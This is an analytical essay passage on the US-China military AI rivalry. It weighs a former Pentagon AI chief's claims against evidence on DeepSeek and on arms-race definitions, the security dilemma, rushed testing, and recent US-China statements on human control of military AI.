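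His example was the Joint Sword exercises around Taiwan. He said Chinese forces were "very rote in their actions" and could not think their way through an operation, so they had to keep rehearsing it by sending landing craft into the strait and flying the routes they would use in an attack.

The repetition Groen cites is weak evidence that the Chinese military lacks imagination. Landing an army across a strait is among the hardest operations in war, so any force would rehearse it. The exercises also put pressure on Taiwan, which is reason enough to repeat them. Elsewhere in the same interview, Groen treated repetition as a way for the US military to learn, urging it to get more "reps and sets" with AI and praising a long series of American experiments.

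Events since then provide better support for his doubts about Chinese command. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that Xi Jinping's purges have removed five of the six men he appointed to China's top military commission in 2022, including the last two with substantial operational experience. The remaining member, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. According to the article, the PLA is running out of experienced commanders while insisting that they are irreplaceable. Officers who have watched these purges have an obvious reason to avoid taking initiative, but this is an inference and doesn't show how they would fight.

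### DeepSeek and the closed-society claim

DeepSeek's R1 model, which became world news soon after the interview, was an early test of Groen's argument about closed societies. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it on their own computers and adapt it. In CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller judged that it performed nearly as well as the best closed American models and had cost much less to develop.

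Censorship had not prevented this, although Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had predicted in 2023 that it would keep Chinese models from approaching the level of ChatGPT. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* explains that censorship mattered less to users than he expected because most businesses want a model to answer customers or solve practical problems, and rarely need to ask it about Tiananmen Square. China strictly censors political information, but DeepSeek was free to publish its model for anyone to study. Groen's phrase "closed information society" did not distinguish between political and technical information.

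His argument is stronger where a military question is also a political one. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 questions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive. It refused to answer fewer than 2% of them, but over 11% of its answers did not match its own reasoning or the question. On Taiwan it repeated the official line. A PLA analyst who asked how the Taiwanese would respond to a blockade would be raising the subject on which the model was least reliable. The PLA could remove the model's political censorship, as the American company Perplexity did, but the analyst would still have to give the answer to a superior who might not want to hear it.

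DeepSeek's history also gives Groen some support. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought Chinese companies were used to following others and lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people, which sounds similar to Groen's complaint about culture. But Liang overcame the problem inside China, with recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. State efficiency does not explain much of his success either, because DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, although its home city, Hangzhou, had generous subsidies for computing power.

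Groen responded in The Cipher Brief with the article *China's Tech Sector Shouldn't Grow at Expense of U.S. Companies*. He wrote that many people suspected DeepSeek of relying on stockpiled American chips and loopholes in export controls, and he presented the company as an example of how Chinese firms gained ground by breaking terms of service, stealing data and smuggling technology. He did not return to the idea that closed societies struggle to innovate. Most of the article criticises US competition regulators for seeking information from Temu, a Chinese online retailer, for their antitrust case against Amazon, and it asks all American policymakers to put national security first.

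Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own, but theft alone would not explain DeepSeek's advances. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that too many American officials still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" operation when "real innovation" was happening there. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, reached the same conclusion. Bansemer and Miller thought the shortage of chips had probably prompted some of DeepSeek's technical advances, including better use of memory.

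Later Chinese models made it harder to treat DeepSeek as an exception. ChinaFile cites rankings from around the end of 2025 by the analysis company Artificial Analysis, in which Chinese laboratories built six of the 20 most capable models and nine of the top 15 open ones. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, though they trail the strongest American models by some months. China's closed society has not stopped it from building excellent AI. Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago warns that censored training data can still make a model less reliable on subjects unrelated to politics, so Chinese models may have flaws that general rankings don't show.

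Groen's warning about "good enough" technology has held up better than his theory of closed societies. He told Americans not to assume that a slower technology would fail, pointing out that Huawei could dominate telecommunications without the most advanced chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat*, saying that China might become the leading supplier of models that anyone could download while Americans competed to build the most powerful one. New America's *To China, DeepSeek is More Than an App* (2025) reports that the Chinese government expected DeepSeek to reduce its dependence on Western technology and help it challenge American leadership in both military and commercial AI.

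## Is it right to describe this as an arms race?

Military AI does not fit the usual scholarly definition of an arms race, which depends on unusually fast growth in military spending. The rivalry between the United States and China is still real, and it could lead both sides to field systems they have not properly tested, which is one of the worst effects of an arms race. Groen seems to have preferred a milder term.

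### "Competition" and "race"

In Rev's transcript of the April 2021 briefing, Groen talked about "competition" and never about a "race". Work came closer to describing a race when he said the country should behave like a politician in an election and "run like you're losing". Groen's most combative line was "we have to be in this fight for sure".

The racing language mostly came from people writing about Groen. Defense One put "AI Race" in its headline, but none of the quotes below it contain the phrase. MeriTalk used "win the AI race" to summarise the commission's report in an article about Groen, and The Cipher Brief referred to the "tech race" when introducing his 2025 interview. The word "existential" also came from others. *Can the US win the AI race with China?* (Malloy, 2021) attributes that view of the struggle to Work and to Safra Catz, the chief executive of the software company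 Oracle and a member of the commission.

The defence press generally reported Groen's warnings without disputing them. C4ISRNET's *JAIC director* reasonably led with his fear of obsolescence. Breaking Defense gave Work a more alarming headline, *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas*, and put the American lead in the other three areas in the line below. Some of the same outlets also published doubts about the framing. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, questioned the label in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), three years before the "danger close" story.

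Other officials have used the full phrase. Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief buyer, warned in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China". More recently, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* The best-known critics were responding to statements like these or to the framing in general, and none seems to have replied to Groen by name. Their objections are still relevant to his views because he shared part of the framing, describing a rival with a deadline and warning of the consequences if the United States was late.

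### What counts as an arms race

Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected to the phrase "arms race" in 2019 (quoted in Mecklin, 2019, *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*). She thought it was inaccurate because countries are competing to research and adopt AI in every part of their economies. She also thought it was dangerous because governments that see the whole competition in military terms may choose policies that make a conflict more likely.

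Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), added a numerical test. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries. The growth must come from the rivalry rather than from domestic pressures, and the countries must have roughly comparable strength and foreign policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 25%.

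Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and rivalry, but he argued that they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

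These figures show that military AI was a small item, but Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small item can grow fast. The commission's target for defence research on AI, $8 billion by 2025 from about $1.5 billion, would have meant growth of about 50% a year over four years, well above Wallace's threshold. (The gap between $1.5 billion and Bloomberg's $5 billion shows how much such estimates depend on what analysts count as AI.) Scharre's conclusion still holds because Wallace was measuring whole military budgets, and an extra $6.5 billion would have raised the Pentagon's budget by less than 1%. China's announced military budget, which covers much more than AI, grew by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025. That is faster than Wallace's norm but below his range for an arms race.

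CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicts many AI arms races among many countries and armed groups, rather than a single contest between Washington and Beijing, because AI is software with civilian as well as military uses. Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace, agreed with Roff that AI did not amount to an arms race, but Mecklin also quotes her warning that China's technological rise could cause "profound disruption to the existing global order".

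Groen's argument could hold even if the US and China are not in an arms race. Scharre compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and pointed out that countries which industrialised early became far more powerful. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia. If AI has similar effects, a country could suffer badly from adopting it late, which is close to what Groen was telling the Pentagon.

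### The security dilemma

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma". The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978 as a situation in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. This isn't always bad for the state that takes them, since a frightened rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, both may end up worse off than before.

Speed is the clearest example in military AI. In 2016 Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors gave decisions to machines that were faster than people but worse at deciding. An army that kept humans in charge might lose, so it would be tempted to automate too. Financial markets have already had a version of this problem, with automated trading contributing to "flash crashes", in which prices plunge within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit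 breakers that halt trading, but war has no regulator that could do the same.

Groen's plans were milder than those Work worried about, since he mainly wanted to get information to human commanders. But in April 2021 he also spoke of "warfare that moves at machine speed" and of a network that could connect "any sensor, any shooter". A Chinese planner would see that such a network shortened the time between detection and attack, whatever the Americans intended. Chinese writers had already imagined a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to follow.

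The other danger is hurried testing. Scharre wrote in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead all of them to deploy unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind. His best evidence comes from an ordinary aircraft, the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people.

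Even a Pentagon as slow as the one Groen described can rush a weapon. Scharre's example was the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to get from first concept to first deployment but went into production before its first test flight. A bureaucracy can waste years on budgets and contracts, then try to recover them by cutting tests. This is a problem for those who, like Groen, want the department to move faster, because testing may be the easiest stage to shorten.

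Groen and Scharre agreed about testing itself. Scharre complained that senior defence leaders sometimes treated safety and ethics as a burden that America's rivals did not carry, a view Groen had publicly rejected.

### How alarm could change the choice

An example with invented numbers shows why both the alarm and the testing matter. Two militaries are each deciding whether to test a new AI system thoroughly or rush it into service. The table gives the value of each choice to one of them, depending on what its rival does. The last row subtracts 1 from the value of rushing to account for Groen's claim that commanders refuse untested systems.

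| Choice | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test thoroughly | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 2 | 1 |
| Rush, but commanders refuse the system | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, if *p* is the chance that the rival tests, testing is worth 3*p* on average and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Testing is better only when *p* is more than one half. A military that puts the chance at 60% should test, because 1.8 is more than 1.6. If an alarming briefing lowers its estimate to 40%, it should rush, because 1.4 is more than 1.2, even though the rival may not have changed its plans. If the rival reasons in the same way, both will rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by testing.

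With Groen's penalty, rushing is worth only *p*, so testing is better if there is any chance that the rival will test, and no worse if there is none. Even a smaller penalty makes testing more attractive. If rushing loses half a point because only some commanders refuse, testing is better when the chance that the rival tests is above one quarter.

Groen's warnings about 2030 in his speeches could make officials more afraid that China would rush, but his insistence on trust gave them a reason to test anyway. That reason depends on commanders actually refusing systems they don't trust. The Osprey's history suggests that the services sometimes press on with a system they badly want, and orders to adopt AI quickly, like those in the Pentagon's 2026 strategy, would make refusal harder.

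More elaborate models give less simple results. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical study of risky technology races, a state that is behind takes dangerous shortcuts when the two sides are very hostile and the gap between them is small. If they are less hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. So it matters whether Americans exaggerate China's hostility as well as its progress. The Chinese experts who thought the PLA was behind, but not hopelessly so, were describing the position in which a state is most tempted to take shortcuts if relations are bad enough.

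### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, even without a real race. But they accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was harsher in 2025, when he called the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but people in the West do nearly all the talking about one, and many who promote it stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes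 technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

There is some historical support for this. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), recall that many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a Nazi bomb that turned out not to exist. Later, American officials dismissed doubts in the Army and Navy about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the United States built weapons to close a gap that didn't exist. Groen was more careful than those officials, since he refused to say how far ahead or behind China was. But he did describe China's stated aim of leading in AI as an aim to dominate it, which is how this sort of exaggeration can begin.

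Much of the recent criticism concerns a different contest, over building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes the US government's AI Action Plan as saying it is "imperative" that the United States and its allies "win this race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first, though it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep saying that it already is. Groen was mostly talking about supply records, sensors and command networks, which China could want even if it had little interest in superintelligence.

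There is good evidence that China does want AI for its military. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) cites reporting that both countries are racing to build AI into their military systems. The PLA's requests for proposals are stronger evidence, since a military requests bids for things it wants to buy, whatever American officials say in speeches. Herman, in an article for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think-tank, lists PLA interest in drone swarms and in processing large amounts of information, as well as an AI program that laid out a warship's electrical system in about a day. The Chinese government had also published its 2030 goals more than three years before Groen took over the JAIC.

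This is a strong reply to the claim that the competition is a fiction, but a weaker one to the claim that each side's actions prompt the other's. When China published its goals, the Pentagon was already making AI central to its plans through the Third Offset, a program that Work had led and that Chinese strategists studied closely. China would probably have wanted military AI anyway. But how fast it fields the technology and how carefully it tests it may still depend on what it expects the United States to do.

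### The case against the commission

Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters in January 2021 that the commission's focus on matching Chinese and Russian investment would encourage arms races. The campaign wanted a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The commission opposed such a ban, partly because it doubted that Russia or China would obey one.

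The press criticism was broader. Salon (2021) reported media critic Jim Naureckas's argument that both parties had long used warnings about falling behind in military technology as a scare tactic, and it cited a US military budget of $738 billion for fiscal year 2020. That figure is a reasonable answer to anyone who says the United States spends too little, but it doesn't address Groen's complaint that a department with so much money still carried data around on hard drives.

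The commission's membership was easy to criticise. Besides Catz and Schmidt, it included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, companies that sell computing services to the government. The commission then recommended more federal spending on AI, and in April 2021 Work told reporters that the Pentagon should "prioritize adoption of commercial AI solutions". Some of that money would naturally go to the commissioners' own companies. A literature review by He and Heeks on the "AI cold war" found critics making the same complaint about technology firms and defence contractors in general. These interests are a good reason to check the commission's claims about China against other evidence, but they don't make the claims false. Engineers at large technology companies were also among the people best able to judge how far behind the Pentagon's software was.

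Critics who say the commission simply promoted an arms race overlook part of its report. Scharre praised the commission for devoting a whole chapter to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war. It warned that unsafe systems could accidentally escalate a conflict, and it wanted better testing at home and international standards developed with allies. It also proposed talks with China and Russia about AI and crises, and wanted both countries to join the United States in promising that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But neither Groen nor Work mentioned talks with Beijing at the April briefing, so reporters who heard only that would have learned about only the competitive half of the program.

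### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed on at least one limit despite their rivalry. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was close to what the commission had proposed, though it was a statement rather than a treaty.

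Unofficial contacts also continued. CNAS (2026) advertised an interview in which Jack Shanahan, Groen's predecessor and the JAIC's founding director, discussed "track 2" conversations about AI, in which American and Chinese experts meet without formally representing their governments. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced an official dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents.

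Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

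Without the text, "involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person sets the limits within which a swarm of drones chooses its own targets. Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but without agreed wording each government can decide for itself what it has promised.

An incident channel could help after an accident, when each side needs to know whether the other meant to attack. It would do less to stop a military from fielding a poorly tested system. To address that problem, Scharre suggested that states explain publicly how they test military AI, even if they keep the technical details secret, and spend visibly on testing so that rivals believe them. In the example above, that would make each side think the other was more likely to be testing.
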